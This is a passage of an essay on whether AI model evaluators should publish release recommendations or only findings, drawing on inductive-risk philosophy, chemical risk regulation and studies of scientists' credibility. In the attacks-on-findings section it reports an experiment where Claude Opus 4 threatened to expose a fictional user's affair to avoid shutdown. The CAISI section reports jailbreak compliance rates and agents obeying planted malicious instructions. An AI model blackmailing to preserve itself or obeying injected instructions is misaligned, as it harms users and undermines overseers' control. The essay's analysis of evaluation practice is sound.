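Vetted release is best when v is between 0.12 and 1.35. General release is best above that range, and the company should hold the model back below it. Like Kendall's analyst, the evaluator leaves that weighing to the decision-maker.

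Critics of the honest broker object that nobody can list every option, so the broker's values still affect which ones are listed. Suppose the evaluator leaves vetted release out of the table. A decision-maker with v = 1 would then choose general release, and one with v = 0.5 would choose no release, although both would have preferred vetted release. The omission changes both decisions, even though the evaluator has said nothing false and given no advice.

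Pielke responds that brokers should usually be groups rather than individuals, because people with different views will notice each other's omissions. This helps, but evaluators often lack the time for it, and the group would still need estimates of benefits, such as how many flaws defenders would fix.

Another objection is that a long list of options can become an excuse for delay, or make a reckless option look respectable by placing it beside sensible ones. An evaluator can partly address the second problem by plainly describing the reckless option's consequences.

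Pielke was writing about democratic governments, and a wider choice would not change a company's profit motive. Publishing the list of options would help more than giving it to the company privately, because the public would then know which alternatives the company had turned down and what the evaluator had expected from each.

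## Whether findings can be free of value judgments

The case for reporting only findings depends on evaluators being able to supply the facts and leave the value judgments to decision-makers. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this is possible. Their examples involve drugs, vaccines and laboratory rats, but AI evaluators face the same difficulty because their evidence also falls short of proof.

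### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists make value judgments when they accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. Everyone in the debate agreed that values affect which problems scientists choose to study, but Rudner thought this proved little, since an opponent could answer that such choices come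 before the science starts.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is and letting other people decide whether to accept it. A scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a decision about the evidence. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, but concluded that scientists should therefore only assign probabilities to hypotheses, not accept them, and leave the decisions to the people who use their findings.

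Jeffrey's best argument was that people use one hypothesis for many decisions. Suppose tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor inoculating a child should want to be surer of this than a vet inoculating a pet monkey. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the batch, the standard will be wrong for one of them. Under the strictest standard, the vet might have to throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. A single probability serves both, much as AISI's results on Claude Mythos Preview served hospitals as well as ministers.

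Jeffrey answered Rudner's point about p by saying that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He did not explain how someone can report a probability without accepting it, and he admitted that difficulties of this kind might be fatal to his view. The problem is less serious in practice, because an error that turns 4% into 5% will change few decisions, while one that turns "reject" into "accept" will change many.

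### One probability, two recommendations

A short calculation shows how Jeffrey's division of labour would apply to the release of an AI model. Let p be the probability that the model would cause serious harm if released. Let L be the cost of wrongly releasing a harmful model, and B the cost of wrongly withholding a harmless one, which consists mostly of benefits that people go without. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing the model then has an expected cost of p × L, and withholding it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Withholding is better if

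p × L > (1 − p) × B, which is the same as p > B / (B + L)

Whether to withhold a model depends on the probability that releasing it would be a mistake and on how much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful delay. Someone who thinks a wrongful release is 99 times as bad should withhold the model whenever that probability is above 1%. Someone who thinks it is 9 times as bad should withhold it only when the probability is above 10%. If an evaluator estimates the probability at 4%, the first person should withhold the model and the second should release it.

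| | L = 99 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold if p is above | 1% | 10% |
| Expected cost of releasing | 3.96 | 0.36 |
| Expected cost of withholding | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recommendation | Withhold | Release |

The two people agree on every fact about the model and still give opposite advice.

Now suppose the evaluator sets L at 99 and publishes only the word "withhold". A reader who would set L at 9 learns that the estimate was above the evaluator's threshold, but not what either number was. If the estimate was 4%, this reader should favour release; if it was 40%, they should agree with the evaluator. The reader also can't tell whether a new safeguard would change the advice. Cutting p to 2% would leave it unchanged, while cutting p to 0.5% would reverse it. And if another evaluator recommends release, the public won't know whether the two disagree about the model, which more testing might settle,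 or about how bad each mistake would be, which it wouldn't.

The evaluator can avoid most of this by publishing the 4% next to the advice. It can also make the advice conditional. At p = 4%, the two options are equally good when L is 0.96 / 0.04 = 24 times B, so it could write: "Withhold the model if you think a wrongful release would be more than 24 times as bad as a wrongful delay." Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, proposes something similar for scientific advice in general. Advisers would state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages for different social goals.

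All this depends on a value for p, which evaluators rarely publish. For example, METR's conclusion about rogue deployments in early 2026 contained no probability. Jeffrey knew that many statisticians thought nobody could justify a number in such cases. Their alternative was the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If L is larger than B, this rule always favours withholding the model, however unlikely the harm. Jeffrey objected that the rule treats nature as an opponent who wants the experimenter to lose. His objection is weaker for AI misuse, where some of the people involved are looking for the worst thing a model can do. But the rule would block almost every release, which makes it little use to a company or a regulator, so evaluators still need at least a rough probability.

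### Choices made before any probability exists

Jeffrey assumed that scientists can reach a probability without making value judgments. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that they often can't. Scientists risk error when they choose a method, classify the data and interpret the results. Decision-makers never hear about many of these choices, so they cannot make them in the scientists' place.

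Her main example is a study that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have examined the same slides from the female rats at least three times. Douglas reproduces their counts, which for the middle of the three doses were as follows:

| Reading | Rats with tumours, no dioxin | Rats with tumours, middle dose | Difference |
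|---|---|---|---|
| 1978, by Dow | 9 of 86 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 points |
| 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 16 of 86 (19%) | 27 of 50 (54%) | 35 points |
| 1990, for the paper industry | 2 of 86 (2%) | 9 of 50 (18%) | 16 points |

The seven pathologists in the 1990 reading used new categories meant to be clearer, but they still had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Pathologists normally guard against bias by not knowing which animals received the chemical, but these pathologists could tell because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers. Counting every doubtful growth as a tumour makes needlessly strict regulation more likely, while counting none makes it more likely that people will be exposed to a dangerous chemical. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 reading.

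The example is limited because in all three readings, rats on this dose had significantly more tumours than rats that got no dioxin. The pathologists' choices therefore affected how dangerous dioxin looked at this dose, not whether it looked dangerous. The new categories may also explain part of the change in 1990. Douglas argues that someone classifying a doubtful slide should take into account the consequences of a mistake that they can foresee. She does not claim that the pathologists' values caused the differences between the readings.

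She also limits the role of values. Scientists can use them to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not as evidence, and wanting something to be true remains a bad reason to believe it. Scientists can leave values out of that decision when the chance of error is negligible or an error would harm nobody.

### No successes in ten runs

The same problem arises in a very simple AI test. Suppose a model makes ten independent attempts to break into a simulated hospital network and fails every time. If its true success rate is q, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − q)^10. Setting this chance at 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate:

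(1 − q)^10 = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The evaluator therefore cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, that the model succeeds about a quarter of the time. The bound would fall below 1% only if the model failed 299 times in a row. Douglas similarly observes that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal a dose that gives cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, but a regulator responsible for millions of people has to care about an effect of that size. Larger studies would help, but one with 200 rats cost about $3 million. AI evaluators face a milder version of this problem. AISI limited Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 299 attempts could use almost 30 billion tokens.

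Whether the evaluator should write that the model is "not capable" of the attack depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as with Rudner's drug and belt buckles. If the task had been to repair a printer driver, ten failures would be plenty, because little would happen if the evaluator were wrong. The same ten failures are far too few for an attack on a hospital. Criminals could run the model a thousand times, and with a success rate of 1% they would break in about ten times, so even 299 failures might not be enough.

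An evaluator who writes "no successes in ten runs, 95% upper bound 26%" leaves most of this judgment to the reader. The evaluator still chooses the 95% level, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels. At 99% confidence the bound rises to 37%, and it takes 459 consecutive failures rather than 299 to bring it below 1%. But this choice does little harm, because any reader who knows the number of runs can recalculate the bound at a different level.

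Testers trying to draw out a model's abilities decide how many prompts to try, which tools to give the model, and when to stop. If they stop early, they may miss a dangerous ability, as the first testers of GPT-4 Turbo did. If they go on for months, they delay a model that may be harmless. They may also give the model more help than any real attacker could, and so report a danger that would not arise in practice. How far they should go depends on which of these mistakes would be worse. Evaluators should disclose the hours spent and the tools used, but a reader who would have wanted another month of testing cannot run it or work out what it would have found.

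Scoring individual runs raises smaller questions of the same sort. Testers must decide whether to discard a run in which the simulated network malfunctioned, and whether a model that finished the task by cheating has succeeded. They can settle some of these questions before they see the results, which at least prevents them from choosing an answer because they like the result it gives.

### How far hedging helps

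*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) agrees that scientists who make plain statements under uncertainty have to make value judgments, but denies that they have to make such statements. They can instead give a range, report what happens under several methods, or put a doubtful assumption into an "if" clause. Betz defends the ideal partly because he wants elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, to set a society's goals.

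Betz takes as his model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its report authors. It lists six states of knowledge, from hardly understanding a quantity to being able to give its full probability distribution, with advice on what to report in each. As Betz reads it, experts who cannot agree on a range should give an order of magnitude instead.

Douglas had already objected that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that scientists need values to decide whether the estimate is accurate enough. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as "coal burns", and that they can report even complete ignorance with confidence.

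Betz is probably right that evaluators can always find a statement this safe. In the hospital example, they could write that the model failed ten times out of ten with certain tools and a certain budget, and hardly anyone could dispute it. But a safer statement usually contains less information. "It is possible that this model could break into a hospital" is beyond dispute, but it doesn't help a hospital decide whether to spend money on its defences. So an evaluator has to decide how far to hedge by weighing the risk of being wrong against the risk of giving readers too little to act on, and that judgment depends on what the readers stand to lose. In a footnote, Betz accepts that value-free advice might lead to worse decisions, or that policymakers might ignore it, but says nobody has supported this with detailed evidence.

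Evaluators also can't always choose how to express a result. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revives Rudner's conclusion by looking at the form in which advisers have to communicate. Suppose an evaluator has to describe a risk as either "low" or "very low" and thinks it lies near the border. The evaluator has to round up or down, and should consider which error would be worse. The same applies when an evaluator has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and the result is close.

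Most philosophers who specialise in the subject now reject the value-free ideal, though Matthew Brown notes that the consensus is not complete. In a critical review of this shift, Stamenkovic (2024) asks philosophers who propose a role for values in science to assess the consequences of their proposals thoroughly. This demand is fair, because if evaluators took the philosophers' conclusion as permission to let their views on AI policy shape their results, readers would have good reason to trust the results less.

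### How American regulators drew the line

Regulators of dangerous chemicals have had to separate findings from decisions in practice. After the Reagan administration took office in 1981, EPA staff sent their new superiors a recommendation on formaldehyde, a chemical used in home insulation. According to Mayo (1988), in *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk*, the new officials revised the assessment instead of signing the recommendation. They deleted the highest risk estimates, played down studies in which rats had developed cancer and emphasised human studies that had found no effect. In this case policy officials rewrote the finding, which is the reverse of an evaluator straying into policy.

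Several disputed decisions, including one on formaldehyde, led to *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators know as the Red Book. Congress had called for the study, and it was produced by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee told agencies to distinguish risk assessment, which means determining how dangerous something is, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it. An assessment has four parts: whether the substance is harmful, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of it people are exposed to, and what overall risk follows.

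Sherman Kent had wanted intelligence analysts to have their own organisation. The Red Book committee wanted a conceptual separation between assessment and decision-making, but it recommended no radical reorganisation because it thought the basic problem was incomplete data, which a new organisation would not fix. According to the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), the committee also wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before making a decision, have outside scientists review it, and follow uniform guidelines. Under those rules, officials could still have rejected the staff's view of formaldehyde, but they could not so easily have changed the assessment without anyone noticing.

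The guidelines matter for inductive risk because assessors have to fill gaps in the data with assumptions, such as whether or not dioxin has a safe dose. According to Douglas, dioxin limits were about 100 times higher in countries that assumed a safe dose than in countries that assumed there is none, such as the United States. A guideline settles such a question once and in public. The answer still depends on values, but it is no longer left to individual assessors, who might decide differently for each chemical.

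Critics think the separation conceals too much. Douglas concluded in her dissertation, *The Use of Science in Policy-Making*, that nobody can claim risk assessment is value-free and that the process must change to allow for this. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) calls the value-freedom of assessments a "façade". It adds that an interested party with enough money can nearly always find a qualified expert with a reasonable case for another method or reading of the data. An AI company that dislikes an evaluator's result could do the same, and an evaluator who had claimed to make no value judgments would struggle to answer.

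The National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the 1983 framework but placed it inside a broader one for making decisions. According to the National Academies, this was partly to make assessments more relevant to risk managers' choices. Levy (2009) writes in *An Overview of "Science and Decisions"* that an assessment should compare the merits of different ways of managing a risk and is not "an end in itself". Assessors were to consider the options from the start, much as Kendall had asked intelligence analysts to do, but managers would still choose among them.

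### How much of the distinction survives

Rudner and Douglas are right that findings can contain value judgments, so an evaluator cannot justify refusing to give recommendations by claiming that the rest of the work is value-free. But findings still differ from recommendations, and the useful test is whether a reader with different values can still use the statement. For example, a reader who sets L at 99 and one who sets it at 9 can both use "p is about 4%", but only one of them should follow "withhold".

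This test divides statements slightly differently from the usual labels. "Not capable" sounds like a finding, but it includes the evaluator's opinion of how much a mistake would matter, which the reader cannot separate out. People who disagree about how bad each error would be can all use "Withhold if a wrongful release would be more than 24 times as bad as a wrongful delay", even though it sounds like advice.

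The effort that testers put into drawing out a model's abilities remains a problem because readers cannot correct for it afterward. A regulator could fix the minimum number of runs and days of testing in advance, as the Red Book's guidelines did for assumptions about chemicals. Until one does, evaluators have to choose for themselves, but this requires only fairly modest value judgments. To decide that ten runs are too few, an evaluator only has to think that break-ins at hospitals are serious, and almost everyone agrees. To write "withhold", by contrast, the evaluator has to say how many times worse a wrongful release would be than a wrongful delay, and reasonable people could differ on that by a factor of ten or more.

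## Whether recommending costs evaluators their credibility

Readers who disagree with an evaluator about how bad a wrongful release would be may also stop trusting its measurements. Sherman Kent feared that intelligence analysts who gave policy advice would lose their audience this way, and AI evaluators have the same practical reason not to recommend for or against a release. Researchers have tested this idea for other kinds of scientists by showing people findings, with or without advice, and asking how much they trust the source. None of these experiments involved an AI evaluator, and their results depend heavily on the kind of advice, which ranges from urging people to act on a problem to backing a candidate in an election.

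### Scientists who give advice

In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked 1,235 American adults to read a biography of a fictional expert, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts. The team published the results in 2017. Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, lists the six versions of the post:

- Wilson reported that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere had passed 400 parts per million.
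- He added information about the risks of climate change.
- He discussed the pros and cons of two policies.
- He urged people to act, without saying how.
- He called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants.
- He called for more nuclear power plants.

Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear power, and Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes even that loss as slight. Trust in climate scientists in general hardly changed. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, and the researchers suspected that some readers thought Wilson was using climate change as a pretext. If so, those readers objected to the particular policy he recommended rather than to his making a recommendation.

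This was a mild test. One of the researchers points out in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* that participants saw only a post promoting an interview, not the interview in which Wilson argued his case. Conservatives also found him less credible whichever post they read, so sticking to the facts gained him nothing with them.

In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by Wilson about one of four dangers. Some versions only described the danger, while others added a proposal that most people would accept or one that many would dislike. For flu, the popular proposal was to put up signs about hand washing, and the unpopular one was to make flu shots compulsory every year. The table shows how much each proposal changed Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale,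 compared with the version that had no proposal.

| Topic | Popular proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 (significant) |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 (significant) | +0.26 (significant) |
| Climate change | +0.29 (significant) | +0.01 |

Three of the four statistically significant changes were gains. The one loss, over compulsory flu shots, was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also rated compulsory flu shots the most controversial proposal, followed by the disputed proposals on climate change, marijuana and severe weather. The proposals' effects on credibility, from worst to best, followed the same order. Four topics are too few to establish a pattern, but the matching order fits Kotcher's explanation.

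Agley, Xiao and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the choice facing evaluators, reported in *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings*. They showed 1,526 American adults a social media post about a study that found face masks could reduce the spread of COVID-19. Half the participants also read the study's recommendation that everyone in the United States start wearing masks immediately. The recommendation made no detectable difference to trust in scientists or to the credibility of the research, although the trial was large enough to detect fairly small effects.

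Agley and colleagues did find signs of a political split. Liberals trusted information from the post's author more when the post included the recommendation, while conservatives trusted it more when the post gave only the findings (p = 0.04). But this was one of five such tests. If politics made no difference, five independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong nearly one time in five. The researchers do not treat the result as definitive.

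A similar split appeared in the Netherlands. *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (van Sebille, Weel and colleagues, 2026) gave 996 people an article by a fictional professor about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found him slightly more credible overall when he urged them to do it. The gain came from readers who were worried about climate change, while the least worried tended to trust him less. In the version with advice, the professor also mentioned having removed his own tiles, and this personal detail may account for part of the gain.

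At least one study did find a loss of trust. According to *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland found in 2020 that people trusted climate scientists less after reading that individuals or governments needed to change what they do. The evidence as a whole suggests that a single piece of advice usually does little harm to a scientist's credibility, and that the risk is mainly among people who already dislike the advice.

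### What people say they want

*Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people. In most countries, most people trusted scientists and agreed that they should engage more in society and policymaking. This makes it hard to claim that the public generally wants experts to stay out of policy. But people who support scientists' involvement in general may still resent a recommendation against their interests. Engaging in policymaking could also include describing options as well as choosing one.

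German surveys suggest that many people do make this distinction. *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 56% of respondents thought political decisions should be based on science when asked about climate change in September 2019, and 81% thought so when asked about COVID-19 in April 2020. Yet agreement that scientists should not get involved in politics also rose when the pandemic began. Some Germans apparently wanted politicians to follow the evidence but did not want scientists to press them to do so.

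Agley and colleagues explain why someone might accept a finding and reject the advice that comes with it. If an expert says it is safe to jump into a pool, the listener only has to believe that the expert knows about pools. If the expert says the listener *should* jump, the expert is also assuming something about what the listener wants, and the listener may have a phone in one pocket and not want to get it wet. To accept advice, people have to trust the adviser's motives as well as their knowledge.

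### Endorsing a candidate

The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden before the 2020 American presidential election. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, measured the effect in an experiment with 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021. Half read about the endorsement, and half read about the journal's new visual design.

Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Both effects are much larger than any in the studies of policy advice. Zhang also offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus. In the control group, 37% of Trump supporters asked for *Nature*'s article, and the endorsement cut this by 14 percentage points. The endorsement raised Biden supporters' trust in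 the journal only slightly and did little to change anyone's opinion of the candidates.

Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"*, reran Zhang's analysis on the same data and confirmed the damage to *Nature*'s credibility. They found weaker evidence for Zhang's finding of a small loss of trust in American scientists generally. So nobody has yet shown that one evaluator's mistake would discredit the rest.

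Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of it. An older experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, which Beall and colleagues describe, found a similar effect of expectations without any party politics involved. A persuasive message from climate scientists raised trust among people who had been led to expect persuasion but lowered it among those led to expect information.

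An evaluator that has always said it may give advice therefore risks less credibility by doing so than one that has promised only findings. AISI has disclaimed responsibility for release decisions since 2023, so if it advised against a launch, it would probably surprise more people than Apollo Research did with its advice on Claude Opus 4. AISI could reduce this risk by announcing a change of role well before it had a model to object to.

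### Why an honest evaluator might stay silent

Fear for their reputation can also distort what advisers report. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who has useful information and wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. The adviser has a reason to lie only because the decision-maker suspects some advisers of being biased towards one option. Morris's example is a social scientist who thinks affirmative action is bad policy but keeps quiet for fear of seeming racist.

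A simplified AI example with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose half of all new models are dangerous and an evaluator's tests are right 80% of the time. One evaluator in five is an alarmist who warns about every model, and the rest honestly report their test results. A company cannot tell the two kinds apart, but it eventually learns whether each model was dangerous and then revises its opinion of the evaluator.

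| What the evaluator did | How the model turned out | Chance that the evaluator is an alarmist | Chance of danger if the same evaluator warns next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warned | Dangerous | 24% | 68% |
| Warned | Safe | 56% | 59% |
| Gave no warning | Dangerous or safe | 0% | 80% |

The company initially thought there was a 20% chance that the evaluator was an alarmist. Even a correct warning raises that estimate, because an alarmist always warns, while other evaluators sometimes miss real dangers. If the evaluator gives no warning, the estimate falls to zero, even if the danger was real.

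Suppose an honest evaluator's tests indicate that a model is dangerous, but the evaluator expects a far more dangerous one next year. If it warns the company now, the company will take its next warning less seriously. It may therefore stay silent to save its influence for the more dangerous model. In Morris's repeated version of the advice model, the adviser cares about reputation only because it wants its good advice to count later.

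If honest evaluators hold back half their warnings, alarmists issue a larger share of those that remain. The chance that a warning is right falls from 70% to 65%, and the chance that an evaluator who warns correctly is an alarmist rises from 24% to 38%. This gives honest evaluators even more reason to keep quiet. In Morris's full model, biased advisers may also hold back to look honest, and if advisers care enough about their reputations, their advice conveys no information.

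This is an argument against relying on reputation alone, and it applies to findings as well as recommendations. Even if recommendations were banned, an evaluator afraid of looking alarmist could stop testing early or bury a worrying result in an appendix. It does help that other people can check a finding. Morris's decision-maker cannot verify what the adviser knows, whereas a company can rerun a test on its own model. But rerunning a test cannot settle whether the model should stay unreleased. An evaluator that wants to give that judgment can at least set its threshold for recommending against release before testing, so that nobody can accuse it of changing the threshold to suit the model.

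Some audiences create the opposite pressure. People who suspect evaluators of being too close to AI companies will read silence as a sign of bias, and an honest evaluator may exaggerate to reassure them. *Careerist experts and political incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2015) builds on Morris's model and finds circumstances in which unbiased experts deliberately take the unpopular side for the sake of their reputations. An evaluator who reports to both companies and safety campaigners faces both pressures, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. It is also hard to find out how often evaluators hold back, because withheld warnings leave little evidence.

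### Attacks on findings

Researchers who made no recommendations have also been accused of alarmism. According to Transformer, a July 2025 critique by AISI said that many studies of scheming relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. AISI compared them with research from the 1970s in which scientists, excited at the prospect of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' use of sign language. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed the critique showed that evaluations were "effectively designed to grab headlines".

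Sacks had also objected to an experiment in which Anthropic gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Aengus Lynch, the lead author, told Transformer that the team had removed the harmless options one by one until the harmful one looked best to the model. He wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risks. His colleague Evan Hubinger replied to critics that the team had always said prominently that the experiment was a stress test, not normal use.

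The study did not advise anyone to withhold a model, but the researchers had chosen what to demonstrate partly for its effect on the public. That gave Sacks's complaint some basis. METR tried to avoid this kind of choice when it picked the heading for its chart on software developers. Sacks's wider claim went too far. AISI had written that its criticisms did not apply to every study, and that it wanted better methods because the risks deserved to be taken seriously.

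One official's hostility is poor evidence of how much credibility evaluators lost. But the episode does show that making no recommendation did not protect the researchers, just as it did not protect the intelligence officials removed that year. Better experiments might have protected the researchers more. AISI singled out a 2024 paper, led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for its strong control condition, which gave critics one less reason to dismiss the result.

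### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

Politicians can also attach a message to findings that evaluators published without recommendations. In September 2025 CAISI, the American safety institute, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. That summer, President Trump's AI Action Plan had called on CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points.

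DeepSeek's models did worse than the American models on most of what CAISI measured. With a common jailbreaking method, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

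In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The public therefore received the findings and the policy message together from the same department, even though the division of labour superficially resembles the one Kent wanted. A reader who distrusts Lutnick has some reason to wonder whether CAISI would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek.

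Zhang's experiment suggests that such an association could damage CAISI's credibility with the administration's opponents, and perhaps with foreign governments, more than a modest technical recommendation would. The comparison is loose, because *Nature* chose to endorse Biden, while CAISI's staff did not write Lutnick's statement. The measurements are fairly easy to check, since anyone can download DeepSeek's models, but a suspicious reader would find it harder to correct for the choice of tests. CAISI measured how often models repeated Chinese government propaganda and had no matching test for U.S. government propaganda.

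### Advice about models and lobbying for tests

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, sees a different risk to evaluators' credibility. *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, points out that many evaluators share funders with the groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so opponents can say these groups are lobbying to keep their friends in work. Leicht therefore wants to separate doing good evaluations from requiring companies to order them. Evaluation firms would become ordinary businesses without a political mission, and safety institutes or civil society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and decide what they test.

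Evaluators have not kept to this division. METR, for example, used its *Frontier Risk Report* to call for periodic outside assessments, the kind of work METR does. Apollo has also taken part in public debate, including in Senate testimony. It argued in January 2024 that trustworthy evaluations matter most when a decision not to deploy a model could cost a company a lot of money, for instance if the company fought the decision in court. Arguments like these may be correct, but the organisations making them stand to gain if legislators agree.

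Beall and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people trust speakers less when they seem to serve their own interests, and more when they speak against those interests. An evaluator appears to serve its own interests when it lobbies for compulsory testing, but it risks losing a paying client when it tells that client not to deploy a model. Apollo took this risk when it advised Anthropic. On this evidence, lobbying for tests should damage an evaluator's credibility more than advising against a particular release.

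Leicht's proposal has a drawback. Evaluators know better than almost anyone how much access a test requires and what they miss when they get only a few days. If they kept out of the debate altogether, legislators would hear about these problems mainly from the companies, which have a stronger financial interest in the outcome than evaluators do. Evaluators could tell legislators how much access a given test needs and declare their own interest, while leaving others to argue that the law should require that access.

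Leicht wants each set of tests to lead to a clear recommendation, from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations", though it need not come from the evaluators themselves. He thinks evaluations lose influence each time a company releases a model after alarming results and nothing bad happens, because people learn to ignore the results. Sceptics could say, for instance, that evaluators had worried about o1 and been wrong. They could not accuse an evaluator of raising a false alarm about o1 if that evaluator had gone on record as having no objection to it.

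This would protect evaluators who approved a release better than those who opposed one. Take the earlier example of an evaluator who considers a wrongful release 99 times as bad as a wrongful delay, and who puts the chance of serious harm at 4%. It should advise against release. If companies ignored that advice for ten such models, the chance that none of them would cause serious harm is

0.96^10 ≈ 66%

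The evaluator would most likely issue ten warnings and see no disaster, so it would look alarmist even if its estimates were right. If companies followed the advice, nobody would find out what the models would have done. The evaluator can defend itself only by publishing the 4% estimate with the recommendation, so that readers know it never predicted a disaster.

### Companies and officials

The experiments tested members of the public, most of whom read one short text by a stranger, but evaluators need credibility mainly with AI companies, government officials and other researchers. Results about climate scientists and doctors also may not apply to AI experts. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticises the assumption that all scientific occupations are alike and examines how people's trust differs between them.

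There is little evidence about officials. *Experimentation at the interface of science and policy* examined how policy trials, including some intended to promote a particular policy, influence political decision-makers. The researchers expected the promotional trials to score below 3 for credibility, but those trials scored 4.2, the same as the average for all the trials. The sample was only 35, and policy trials differ from AI evaluations. Officials also have party loyalties. If an evaluator offends an official's party, the official may react much as Zhang's Trump supporters did and, unlike them, can cut the evaluator's budget.

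Other researchers may object to advice that the public would accept. *Advocacy*, an interview study of 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that colleagues will doubt a scientist's objectivity. The second is a serious concern for an evaluator because few outsiders can judge its methods, so companies and ministers rely partly on other experts' opinion of it.

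A company's own staff can read the full report, question the testers and repeat some of the tests, so they have much less need than a newspaper reader to infer an evaluator's competence from its opinions. Advice could still make a company less willing to share its next model. Apollo's record is somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI chose to work with Apollo twice after Anthropic had published Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4. The two companies reportedly might stop giving new models to AISI, even though AISI gives no advice on releases.

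## Whether recommendations change decisions

Evaluators can risk some credibility by giving advice, and they gain from giving it only if decision-makers act on it. Few AI evaluators have advised on a release. The clearest case is Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, but it is hard to learn from because Anthropic would probably have repaired the model anyway. Fields such as disaster warnings, transport safety and drug approval have a longer record of advice. Even there, decision-makers who follow advice may have already intended to do the same thing.

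### Warnings of floods and storms

Disaster researchers have long told officials to include instructions in their warnings. *Communication of Emergency Public Warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies of warning systems and how people respond to them. It concluded that a warning should cover the hazard, the area at risk, the time left, the source of the warning and the action people should take. Officials can't assume that people already know how to protect themselves. Even "get to high ground" is too vague, because people differ over what counts as high. The warning should name a landmark or a place to go.

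People also tended to ignore an instruction if the warning did not explain it in a way that made sense to them, and they followed advice from elsewhere instead. Mileti and Sorensen thought officials could be definite about the action while admitting they were unsure of the danger. In their example, officials say they can't know whether there is a bomb in a skyscraper, but they recommend leaving now. An evaluator who puts the chance of serious harm at 4% could likewise advise against a release.

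Most of this research comes from real emergencies, where a warning with clear instructions may also have been better in other ways. An experiment can isolate the effect of the instructions. *Tornado warning guidance and graphics* describes one in which adding advice on how to take shelter improved people's understanding of a tornado warning, their ability to decide what to do, and their confidence that they could protect themselves. But the researchers measured what people thought of the message, not whether anyone took shelter.

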